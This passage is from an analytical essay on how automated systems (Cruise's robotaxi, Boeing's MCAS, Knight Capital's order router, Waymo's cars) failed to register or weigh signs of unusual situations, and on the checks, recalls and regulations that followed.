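| Seconds after impact | Sign | What the system took it to mean | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Raised leg near the left of the car | An object beside the car | Side collision; pull over |
| 0.23 | Left front wheel ran over the woman | A wheel needing anti-lock braking | No change in the diagnosis |
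| 0 to 8.8 | Her feet and lower legs in view of the left wide-angle camera | Briefly detected, never identified or tracked | None |
| 3.8 | Left front wheel spinning as her body resisted the car | Loss of grip | Traction control |
| 5.8 | Left rear wheel turning out of step with the others | A fault in the car | Stopped the car |

The last sign, the uneven turning of the wheels, made the car stop dragging the woman, but only because the software made a second wrong diagnosis. Cruise's software monitored the car for malfunctions and moved it into a "degraded state" when it found one. The wheels were turning unevenly because the woman's legs were in the way, but the software treated this as a vehicle failure. It responded to that kind of failure by stopping the car, which happened to be right.

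That was lucky, since the car could have traveled up to 100 feet while pulling over. Exponent describes this last response as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that Cruise's own definition of the state implies gradual slowing, and the car took another three seconds to stop. Evidence that someone was under the car would have justified braking as hard as possible.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash, which places it within the scope of ISO 21448. It also concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

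### The same label inside the company

Cruise's staff also worked at first from a description that understated the crash. Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. One later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps". Even so, the incident team rated the crash as a minor collision, based on the remote assistance centre's report, and raised it to the most serious level only two hours later. At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise director worked out from the centre's data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it.

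That day, engineers asked whether Cruise should ground its cars until it had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided the data did not justify it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. Cruise also failed to point out the dragging to most of the officials it briefed. On 24 October, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits.

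### The recall

Cruise stopped all its driverless cars on 26 October and issued a safety recall for 950 vehicles in November. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), after a car hit a pedestrian lying low in its path, the collision software could make the car pull over when it should stay put. Cruise updated the software and said that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The filing does not explain how the updated software recognises such a collision, so outsiders cannot tell whether Cruise corrected the method for locating an impact or only made the car stay still more often.

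Cruise estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 35 million miles a year, and the fleet could expect one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

### A check on the diagnosis

In both cases, data already on board contradicted the diagnosis. On the Boeing aircraft, a nose that was too high would have raised both sensor readings, but one stayed normal. The Cruise car's front wheel ran over the person, who then held back its rear wheel several seconds later, which does not fit a side collision. Neither system rechecked its diagnosis against the evidence. Boeing's software kept reading the one sensor that had produced the error. Cruise's software does not appear to have revised "side collision", although Cruise redacted much of the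 detail on how that part worked.

The check would have been easier on the 737. It needed one subtraction, using data the plane recorded many times a second, and Boeing had already written software to do it for the alert. There was also time to do it on Ethiopian 302. MCAS does not operate while the flaps are extended, so the sensors had disagreed for more than a minute before it first activated.

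At Cruise, the strongest signs came from the wheels, which began to behave abnormally only after the car had moved off, so a check based on them could have shortened the dragging but not prevented it. Before that, the software had the anti-lock braking event, the camera's view of the pedestrian's legs, and the fact that it could no longer detect her anywhere, though it had tracked her until 0.3 seconds before the impact. Her disappearance was the most useful sign, because being unable to locate something the car has just hit is a reason not to move, even if the software doesn't recognise a leg.

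Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until its system has an unambiguous position for every pedestrian and other vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it. He also thinks the Cruise car should have waited briefly for the remote operators, who were connected within five seconds. However, they first described the crash as minor, which leaves some doubt about what they would have advised.

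### When the standard procedure is usually right

A designer could object that lowering the nose is the right response to most high angle-of-attack readings, that pulling over is the right response to most minor collisions, and that a procedure that works nearly every time should not depend on a check that may itself go wrong. A car that stops in a traffic lane can also cause a second crash. Koopman suspects that Cruise's engineers were under pressure too, because the company's stranded cars had been blocking streets and drawing heavy criticism.

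The objection fails for MCAS, because real and false high angles of attack look the same only to software that reads one sensor. Software that compares both sensors can tell them apart, and lowering the nose in response to a false reading is almost always wrong. Comparing the sensors can do harm only if one fails on a flight when the nose really is too high. If each happened independently on one flight in 100,000, both would happen together on one in ten billion. Even then the pilots would lose only some help with the handling, and could still lower the nose themselves. High angles of attack are also so rare in ordinary airline flying that false readings may have caused a large share of all MCAS activations, though no published count settles this.

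The objection is stronger for Cruise, since no single comparison distinguishes a person beside the car from a person under it. But waiting would add little risk overall, because the car would wait only after hitting something other than a vehicle, a distinction that Cruise's software already made. Suppose that standing still for ten seconds after such a collision led to a serious second crash one time in 100,000, and that dragging a person is about equally bad. Waiting would then be the better choice if more than one such collision in 100,000 left someone under the car. The true proportion is unknown, but it is hard to believe it is lower. Stopping unnecessarily can also be dangerous, and Cruise later recalled its software over unexpected braking, which can lead to rear-end collisions. But those cars were braking while driving, whereas a car that has just hit someone has already stopped.

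Requiring two sources to agree can be unsafe for an emergency brake, because it can stop the car from braking when failing to brake could be fatal. The Tesla at Delray Beach required its camera and radar to agree, and it never braked. The rule would have been safer for MCAS and Cruise's pull-over, because the plane could fly without MCAS and the car could wait a few seconds before pulling over.

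## Signs known in one part of the system and not passed on: Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, went on buying and selling shares for about 45 minutes to fill customers' orders that were already complete. Knight lost more than $460 million. Another part of the order-handling system had registered that the orders were complete, but no link carried this information to the program. Boeing's and Cruise's software, by contrast, had data that contradicted a wrong diagnosis and did not use it.

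The main account is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight consented to it without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### What an order router does

A large broker can trade a share on many exchanges and other venues, and a program called an order router decides where to send each order. Knight's router, SMARS, received a customer's order (the "parent" order) from Knight's other systems and sent one or more "child" orders to outside venues, depending on how many shares were available there. SMARS usually accounted for 1 percent or more of all trading in US-listed shares.

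Suppose a customer places an order for 1,000 shares, the parent order. The router sends a child order for 600 to one exchange and another for 400 to a second. If the first exchange supplies only 300, the router sends a new child order for the missing 300. The router has to stop once the total reaches 1,000. The exchanges cannot detect when that happens, because each receives only child orders, which look like ordinary requests for a few hundred shares. The router therefore needs a running count of the shares already traded for each parent order.

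### Old code on one of eight servers

Knight lost that count through a series of changes over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed shares to an earlier point in the router's sequence, so that another application could use it. Nobody retested Power Peg, which from then on would not stop when an order was complete.
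3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for the Retail Liquidity Program, a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes/no marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July a technician copied the new code to the router's eight servers in stages and missed one. Knight did not require a second person to check, and nobody noticed.

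Knight would probably have lost little or nothing if it had deleted the old code, retested it, chosen a new flag or updated the eighth server.

On 1 August the seven updated servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag started Power Peg, which sent out child orders in rapid sequence regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded.

The router handled 212 parent orders in this way, which led to 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The SEC's (2013) press release on the settlement gives 4 million as the number of orders sent, but the settlement order applies the figure to executions. On average, each of these customer orders produced about 19,000 trades, most likely of around 100 shares each.

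Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In another 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not have and would need to buy back. Its loss on these positions, which totaled $6.65 billion, was about $10 million for every minute the router ran. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

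### Where the signs appeared

Knight's systems recorded the problem in at least four places:

| Sign | Available from | Where it appeared | Why it did not stop the router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors naming Power Peg | About 8:01 a.m. | 97 automatic e-mails to a group of staff | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |
| Parent orders already complete | Soon after the market opened at 9:30 | Another part of the order-handling system | It did not send the information to the router |
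| Position far above its limit | Soon after 9:30 | An account for trades that the systems could not match | The limit did not block orders |
| Unusually large positions | At the open | A risk-monitoring screen | It had no alarms and could not block orders |

The e-mails came first, nearly an hour and a half before the damage began. They were triggered by other orders that were also eligible for the new scheme but meant for trading before the open. They mentioned the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so the name alone was a sign that something was wrong. The wording may have been misleading, though, since a message that an abandoned function is disabled sounds reassuring. The SEC does not report how many similar e-mails arrived on other mornings, so it is hard to judge how much these stood out.

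The record of completed orders was the most useful of the four signs because it needed no interpretation. Knight's system had already recorded that the customers had their shares, and it only had to send that information to the router. Uber's software in Tempe would have had to work out where a pedestrian was going from uncertain measurements.

The surplus trades collected in what Knight called the 33 Account, which temporarily held, among other things, trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million. The unwanted position was over 3,000 times that size, and at the morning's average pace it would have passed the limit in about a second. But no automatic control enforced the limit. Knight knew how to build such a control, because it had one that shut down certain strategies of one trading group when their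 losses exceeded a limit.

When the market opened, senior staff saw on the monitoring screen, PMON, that a large volume of positions was building up in the 33 Account. However, PMON did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to know them already. Its figures also lagged and became inaccurate during heavy trading. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

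Knight's systems captured the signs and in most cases computed them correctly, so the first "no" among the six questions asked of each case is to the fourth, whether the result reached the component that decides what to do. Staff also learned of the problem almost at once, but by a route that did not let them stop it quickly.

### Comparing orders out with orders in

Knight checked for erroneous orders in three systems that came before the router, but those checks could not help because the 212 customer orders were correct and the error arose later. The router had a price check, which kept a parent order and its child orders within 9.5 percent of the best price on the market when the parent order arrived. It did not limit how many child orders the router could send, and it did not apply to orders for the opening auction that Knight received before the open, including the 212.

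The SEC said Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. In the example above, the control would add the shares already traded for the customer to those in child orders still waiting at an exchange. It would block the next child order if that order would take the total above 1,000.

On average, each of the 212 orders produced about seven trades, or roughly 700 shares, a second. At that rate, a control of this kind would have stopped an order for 500 shares within the first second and one for 5,000 shares in about seven seconds. The SEC does not give the sizes of the orders but describes them as small. Even if the control had taken a full minute to work, the loss would have been nearer $10 million than $460 million.

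A much cruder limit would also have helped. If Knight had allowed 1,000 trades per customer order, far more than a small order should need, the router would have reached the limit in less than two and a half minutes.

The comparison has to use a separate count, though. Power Peg originally had such a check, but Knight accidentally disabled it when it moved the counting function. A second check that relied on the same function could have failed too. The other part of Knight's system, which had correctly registered the orders as complete, could have supplied the separate count.

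### The attempted repair

Knight had no procedure for a serious incident of this type and relied mainly on its technology staff, who looked for the cause while the router was still sending orders to the market. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made things worse, because further customer orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers too.

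The SEC does not explain why the staff removed the new code, but undoing the latest change is a normal response when software starts to misbehave just after an update. As in the Boeing and Cruise cases, the diagnosis was wrong. The problem came from the one server that lacked the new code, not from the code itself, and removing it from the other seven caused the same problem there. The SEC does not say when the staff did this or how much of the loss followed.

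The staff could have limited the damage without a diagnosis, because disconnecting the router would have stopped the orders whatever the cause. The SEC concluded that they needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. That decision is hard to improvise, because Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares and shutting down one of its main routers would have delayed genuine customers' orders. But an unnecessary shutdown of a few minutes would have lost Knight some business and goodwill, which is small compared with $10 million a minute. A firm can make that comparison in advance and write down when to disconnect.

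### Whether a fault inside the system counts

The market was normal that morning, the customers' orders were ordinary, and Knight had prepared for the new scheme. It is reasonable to call this a botched software installation and conclude that the remedy is a better installation procedure. In a car, a mistake like this would fall under ISO 26262, the standard for faults, not ISO 21448.

That description is correct for the router alone. But the situation was unforeseen for the rest of Knight's system, because the designers had provided no suitable response to a router that did not stop. The other components worked as they would on any other morning. The e-mail program sent notices to people who did not read them, the account took in the trades, and the screen showed the positions.

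The sign of novelty in this case was the system's own output, which made it easier to detect than the signs in the earlier cases. Software can detect that a router has bought more shares than the customer ordered just by counting, whereas it must interpret the world correctly to detect a crossing trailer or a shortage of lasting buyers.

The method works best where the designer knows exactly how output should relate to input, as with parent and child orders. No similar formula gives the correct number of times a car should brake on a journey. Comparing totals would also miss output that is wrong but normal in quantity, for example if the old code had bought the right number of shares in the wrong company.

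### An earlier warning

Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to a system that produced bad output. In October 2011, it used test data to rehearse disaster recovery over a weekend, and on Monday morning one of its trading desks was still using the data to generate automatic price quotes. Knight responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding an item to a checklist. It did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons.

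When Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, they similarly did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. They mostly listed the existing controls, confirmed that these worked, and concluded that Knight met its legal duties.

Daniel Hawke, who led the SEC's market abuse unit, said in the press release that brokers must look at each component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions". That standard is fairer than expecting Knight to have predicted the actual chain of events, which involved a reused flag, a moved function and a missed server.

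### The market access rule

The law already required most of the safeguards Knight lacked. In November 2010, after the Flash Crash, the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through their connection.

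The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has two main financial requirements for a broker's controls, which must be reasonably designed to meet both. The controls must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. They must also reject erroneous orders, meaning those that fall outside suitable limits on price or size, either individually or over a short period, "or that indicate duplicative orders".

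The rule began to apply in July 2011, though the SEC postponed some requirements until the end of November. It was fully in force when Knight broke it. This was the SEC's first case under the rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of its loss, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

The rule's weak point was the phrase "reasonably designed", which leaves each firm to judge its own controls. The rule also requires the chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he was certifying the controls themselves.

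### Limits and stop controls in 2025 and 2026

The rule is still in force, and US examiners still find gaps that resemble Knight's. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the industry body that supervises US brokers, describes firms that rely on several separate control systems without considering them together. Others set unreasonable limits or exempt certain types of order from price checks, as Knight's price cap exempted orders for the opening auction. FINRA recommends controls that cover all orders in all trading sessions, and regular tests of whether automatic blocks trigger. It does not report how many firms have each problem, so its findings cannot show whether controls have improved since 2012.

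European guidance addresses the kind of fault that occurred at Knight more specifically. In a February 2026 briefing for national supervisors, the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA (2026), said that limits on individual child orders are not enough. Firms should also check the running total of child orders against the size of the parent order, which Knight's router did not do, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". The briefing is not binding, but it explains existing rules that are.

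The briefing describes two kinds of automatic limit. A *hard block* stops an order, and the trader cannot override it. A *soft block*, set at a lower threshold, gives a warning that the trader can dismiss. EU firms that trade by algorithm must have hard blocks, and ESMA strongly recommends soft ones. At these firms, the trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and an alert can lead the firm to cancel orders or shut down an algorithm. ESMA does not accept an IT department as the independent team, because IT staff lack the power to challenge a trader.

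If these rules had applied to Knight and worked, a hard block would probably have stopped the router before anyone had to understand the fault. Whether they work depends on how firms apply them. In 2024, two years after a sudden market fall in the Nordic countries, ESMA and national supervisors reviewed firms' controls on outgoing orders. Most firms had such controls, but their practices varied and were "not always robust". ESMA now suggests that firms consider retesting an algorithm after changing how it divides or routes orders, which would have covered Knight's 2005 change, when it moved the counting function.

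Firms also choose their own limits, and one that is too loose offers little protection. FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations* reports an $85,000 fine under the market access rule. In what appears to be the same settlement, FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes a price check that allowed orders up to 5 percent away for shares above $50, although the exchange's guideline for clearly erroneous trades was 3 percent. The check also missed orders that clients had amended electronically at a predecessor firm. Until July 2025, the firm had no proper system for reviewing its traders' overrides of soft blocks.

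## Signs recognised but outweighed or forgotten: Waymo at closed lanes, police traffic control and floods

On 20 April 2026, a driverless Waymo car detected water ahead that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and drove on into the flood. The car had the information it needed, whereas Knight Capital's router never received the record that could have stopped it. Between April and November, Waymo counted 24 incidents in which its cars entered closed freeway lanes. In May, one of its cars stopped for a police officer, lost sight of the officer, and moved off into a collision.

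Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its driverless taxis serve over half a million trips a week on ordinary streets, according to a company statement in CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. They began using freeways in November 2025.

In each incident, the software may have failed to perceive the sign that the situation was unusual, given it too little weight, or acted on it and then stopped taking it into account. The public evidence is often not enough to tell which of these happened. Most of it comes from Waymo's own recall filings and from press summaries of the two latest filings. In its filings on floods and on construction zones, Waymo left blank the space on NHTSA's recall form for the cause of the defect.

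### The flooded road

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says that one of its cars "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The car had no passengers and was on a road with a 40 mph limit, in San Antonio, Texas, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo described the defect as affecting "higher speed roadways", which suggests that the car would have stopped on a slower road.

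Perception therefore worked, at least in part. The software computed that the car might be unable to cross, and the car slowed, so the result reached the component that controls speed. Of the six questions asked of each case, the first with the answer "no" is the fifth, whether that component gave the sign enough weight.

Slowing is a good first reaction to water of unknown depth. A car that brakes gently, at 3 m/s², needs about 53 metres to stop from 40 mph but less than 8 metres from 15 mph, so a slow car can examine the water until it is almost at the edge. It still has to decide whether to go in. Driving slowly removes much of the danger on ice or loose gravel, but deep water can stall or float a car at any speed, so slowing does little to help unless the car also stops.

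Waymo did not explain why the car kept going. Its designers may have worried that a car stopped in a fast lane would cause a rear-end crash. Waymo also didn't disclose what probability the software assigned to the water being impassable, and "potentially" could mean 5 percent or 90 percent. If the probability was low when the car clearly could not cross the water, the failure was partly one of perception.

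On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads likely to flood. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. In May, NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the company was still developing a final remedy. CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas the same month because its cars were entering flooded streets. The report does not date those entries, but the pause suggests that the April restrictions were not enough.

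### Closed lanes in April and May

| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened | Waymo's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Phoenix | Six entries past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | The cars did not recognise the signs |
| 18 May | San Francisco Bay Area | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction | The software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both |
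| 1 October to 6 November | Several freeways, not all named in press reports | Eight closed-lane incidents | "Unusual circumstances" |
| 9 November | Not named in press reports | Three more | "Unusual circumstances" |

The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed in June and amended on 2 July. The figures in the last two rows come from the November filing, as reported by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

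The Phoenix case looks like a failure of recognition, since Waymo stated that the cars "did not recognize and drove past" the closure signs. That could mean that the camera missed a sign, or that the software detected it without working out that it closed the ramp. The closures were planned, so Waymo could have put them on its maps before the cars set off. Its first countermeasures included better awareness of freeway closures.

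In the Bay Area a month later, Waymo gave two causes joined by "and/or" without saying which applied to which of the seven cars. It also did not identify the "other freeway hazards" that the cars were avoiding. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that drove through a construction zone in May, told CBS News that there were signs and lights and that the car sped up. He told The Washington Times (2026) that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. His account is consistent with the car trying to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger cannot tell what the software computed.

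### Why a closed lane can look safe

Driving software commonly compares possible paths by giving each a cost and choosing the lowest. Waymo has not published the costs its cars use, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose a crash costs 10,000 points, and merging traffic gives the car a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash if it stays in its lane. Staying then costs 10 points. The sensors detect nothing in the closed lane next to it, so the only cost of moving there is whatever penalty the software adds for entering a closure:

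| How the software treats the closure | Cost of staying | Cost of the closed lane | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not recognise it | 10 | 0 | Enter |
| Recognises it, small penalty | 10 | 5 | Enter |
| Recognises it, large penalty | 10 | 50 | Stay |

The car moves the same way whether its software fails to recognise a sign or recognises it but gives it too little weight. Only the software's internal records would show which had occurred.

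The example also shows why this kind of software tends to favour a closed lane. The lane is empty because it is closed, and the sensors may not yet detect dangers farther ahead, such as workers or a missing road surface. A planner that counts only detected objects will rate such a lane as the safest on the road, unless its designers assign a high penalty to the closure itself.

Even a large penalty for entering a closed lane can be outweighed. If a truck has stopped ahead and the chance of a crash is 1 in 100, staying in lane carries an expected penalty of 100 points, so the car enters the closed lane. That may be correct if the closed lane is empty. Waymo could not rank construction zones above everything else, because some "other freeway hazards" could justify crossing a line of cones.

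SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* mentions reports that Waymo had made its software drive more aggressively. Such a change could make the cars more likely to steer around obstacles, but Waymo's filing does not mention one, and SlashGear does not show that it affected these incidents.

### The June recall

Waymo suspended freeway trips on 19 May, and on 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. It started installing new software on 16 June, resumed freeway trips on 25 June and had updated every driverless car by 29 June. According to Waymo's amended filing with NHTSA, the update did the following:

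- improved recognition of freeway construction zones
- gave these zones more appropriate priority over other hazards
- slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one
- improved the car's response to emergency vehicles when it detected that it might be in one.

Waymo also changed its operations to better identify planned construction zones and to let remote assistance staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

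The first two changes match the two stated causes. The third is a different kind of improvement because it lets the car respond before it is certain. For example, a car that estimates a 30 percent chance that it is in a construction zone can slow down. On an open freeway, though, slowing for every ambiguous cone creates its own hazard.

### The autumn incidents and the freeway ban

The eleven new incidents took place between 1 October and 9 November, a period about as long as that of the first thirteen. Waymo had added freeway service in Austin, Texas, in September, and without the freeway miles driven in each period, the counts are not enough to tell whether the update reduced the incident rate. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the new incidents.

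Three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* dates this to 5 November. The filing lists three incidents together on 9 November, and it is unclear whether they are the same incidents.

On 6 November, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic in a manoeuvre called a traffic break. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars join the freeway with their lights on and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where crews can clear debris or deal with an accident.

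The software must have detected the patrol cars at least as objects, since the car steered around them. The public accounts leave open whether it failed to recognise them as police cars, recognised them but had no rule for weaving ones, or had a suitable rule but gave more weight to making progress. In the second case, it would have responded as it would to most slow vehicles on a freeway, by overtaking. That failure would resemble the one in the Flash Crash, when a program treated heavy trading as a sign that it could sell faster.

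Hogan was also confused when he first encountered a traffic break, after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Drivers can do that without knowing what the manoeuvre is called if they treat odd behaviour by a police car as a reason for caution.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, barred Waymo's cars from all California freeways on 11 November and announced the order on 17 November. It called their freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers present. The DMV had gained the power to impose such targeted restrictions in April, under rules described in its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

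Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too, its second such halt of the year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*. It kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed lanes and one for manual traffic control, each covering 4,488 vehicles. When Rivers wrote on 30 November, Waymo still had no software fix for the closed lanes, and its cars were staying off freeways.

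### The officer who disappeared from view

The second of those recalls followed a collision on 8 May. Police officers were directing traffic at an intersection, and one signalled the Waymo car to stop. It stopped completely at the stop line, according to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, an Italian summary of the filing. According to *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on AutoSpies, a minor car site, passing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

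So the software perceived the signal and at first gave it enough weight, but the signal stopped influencing the car once the officer was out of sight.

A traffic light displays its instruction for as long as the instruction applies, so a car can usually follow it by checking the current colour. A police officer directing traffic raises a hand for only a second or two, but the order to stop stands until the officer cancels it. The software therefore has to keep track of the order after the hand goes down, and of the officer, who is probably still there behind the traffic.

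A rough calculation strongly supports waiting. Suppose an officer holds a line of cars for 40 seconds on average, and a truck hides the officer for 3 seconds. If the officer is equally likely to release the cars at any moment, the chance that the release came during those 3 seconds is about 3 in 40, or 7.5 percent. The order to stop still stands in more than nine cases out of ten. A car that waits unnecessarily loses a few seconds until the officer reappears.

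A program could handle this with a simple record:

1. When an officer signals the car to stop, record that the car must wait.
2. While the record exists, keep the car stopped even if the light is green and the intersection looks clear.
3. Delete the record only when an officer waves the car on.
4. If the officer seems to have left, or a set time passes, ask a person in remote assistance.

If the software mistakes a pedestrian's wave for an order to stop, a car with this record stays put until someone releases it, whereas a car without memory pauses for only a second. This may explain why a designer would keep the memory short. The fourth step limits the delay but depends on a person answering promptly.

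AutoSpies concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, and this is the most likely explanation. The software may instead have remembered the order but, after a few seconds, given more weight to the clear intersection. In that case, a longer memory alone would not have fixed the problem. The collision also happened because the car could not detect the other vehicle behind the obstruction and treated the part of the intersection it could detect as the whole intersection.

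Waymo's cars had already shown a related weakness at school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals in mid-September, four months after the collision, according to AutoSpies. Waymo finished the rollout on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies attributes part of the delay in publishing the recall to talks between NHTSA and Waymo about how driverless cars should handle manual traffic control.

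### Why one repair did not cover the next closure

After Phoenix, Waymo worked on how its cars recognise and respond to freeway closures. The next cars drove between cones. The June update covered cones and construction zones. It also improved the response to emergency vehicles, but Waymo described this improvement as applying when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone. A traffic break involves patrol cars on an otherwise ordinary freeway, with no construction zone, so if Waymo built the update as described, the new response to emergency vehicles would not have activated on Interstate 280.

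Narrow repairs do not explain what happened in Burlingame, however, because the June update was meant for active construction closures like the one there. Either the update did not work reliably on such closures, or this one differed from earlier ones in a way that Waymo has not made public. The DMV stressed that the November incidents came after Waymo had taken corrective action over similar ones in May.

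A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" in refining the technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments". This is partly fair, since Waymo can send a correction to every car it owns, whereas each human driver has to learn separately, and the company reports far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. But "unusual circumstances" is a poor description of road works, because drivers on US freeways meet closed lanes all the time. Waymo's cars had entered closed freeway lanes thirteen times by the end of May.

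Critics think the method itself is the problem. Hogan argues that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of rules, and that people improvise order when the usual signals fail. He expects Waymo to meet these situations one at a time, "recall by recall". The earlier recalls listed in Parks's *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* support him, since each dealt with a particular kind of object or scene: chains and gates, utility poles, towed vehicles, school buses or floods. The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, have gone further and demanded that California revoke Waymo's licence, according to SlashGear.

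Other companies may have the same problem. In a letter about driverless cars in general, the U.S. Department of Transportation wrote that NHTSA had identified "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers. Some cars had failed to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke or traffic cones.

A broader repair would rely on something that different closures have in common, such as the behaviour of other drivers. If a queue of cars stands beside an empty lane, or everyone stays behind a police car, that is evidence that the space ahead is off limits, even if the software cannot identify the reason. The evidence is imperfect, because drivers also queue for a busy exit next to an open lane, and a closed ramp may have no other traffic. But software could use it to weigh against entering the empty space and to slow the car while it gathers more information.

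Waymo could also treat one car's entry into a closure as a sign to send the others another way. The incidents came in clusters, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November, and cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same place. Rerouting the other cars only works if a person or program notices the first entry quickly. The June changes to remote assistance may have helped with this, though Waymo did not describe a fleet-wide warning.

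California's new rules instead let local emergency officials notify the company directly and declare a temporary zone that driverless cars must not enter. The company must direct any cars inside the zone to leave within two minutes. At a fire or a crime scene, the car then doesn't have to interpret what its sensors detect. The rules suit a traffic break less well, because the police are moving along the freeway and a car can pass them in seconds. At an intersection, the car still has to recognise an officer's raised hand, because it gets no other notice.

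## Doubt referred to a person: Waymo, school buses and the San Francisco power cut

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a question to a person in Michigan. The person gave the wrong answer, and the car drove past the bus. The answer to all six questions asked of each case is "yes" here, including the last, whether the system referred the matter to a person. Three weeks earlier, during a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars had sent so many requests at once that its staff could not keep up, and the delays added to the gridlock.

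### What a remote agent can do

When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to remote assistance agents, and an agent with the right certification answers. *Fleet response*, Waymo's 2024 explainer, compares this to "phone-a-friend". The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A lot of the reactions to Waymo AVs using human intervention*.

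In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) gives an unusual road closure as an example of when the company's driverless trucks would request help. In Waymo's reply, remote assistance tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The software keeps control of the car and can reject the advice. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used the tool outside training.

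Unlike the operator in Uber's test car, who had to watch the road the whole time, Waymo's remote agents do not monitor cars between requests. They therefore cannot catch a mistake that the software has not flagged.

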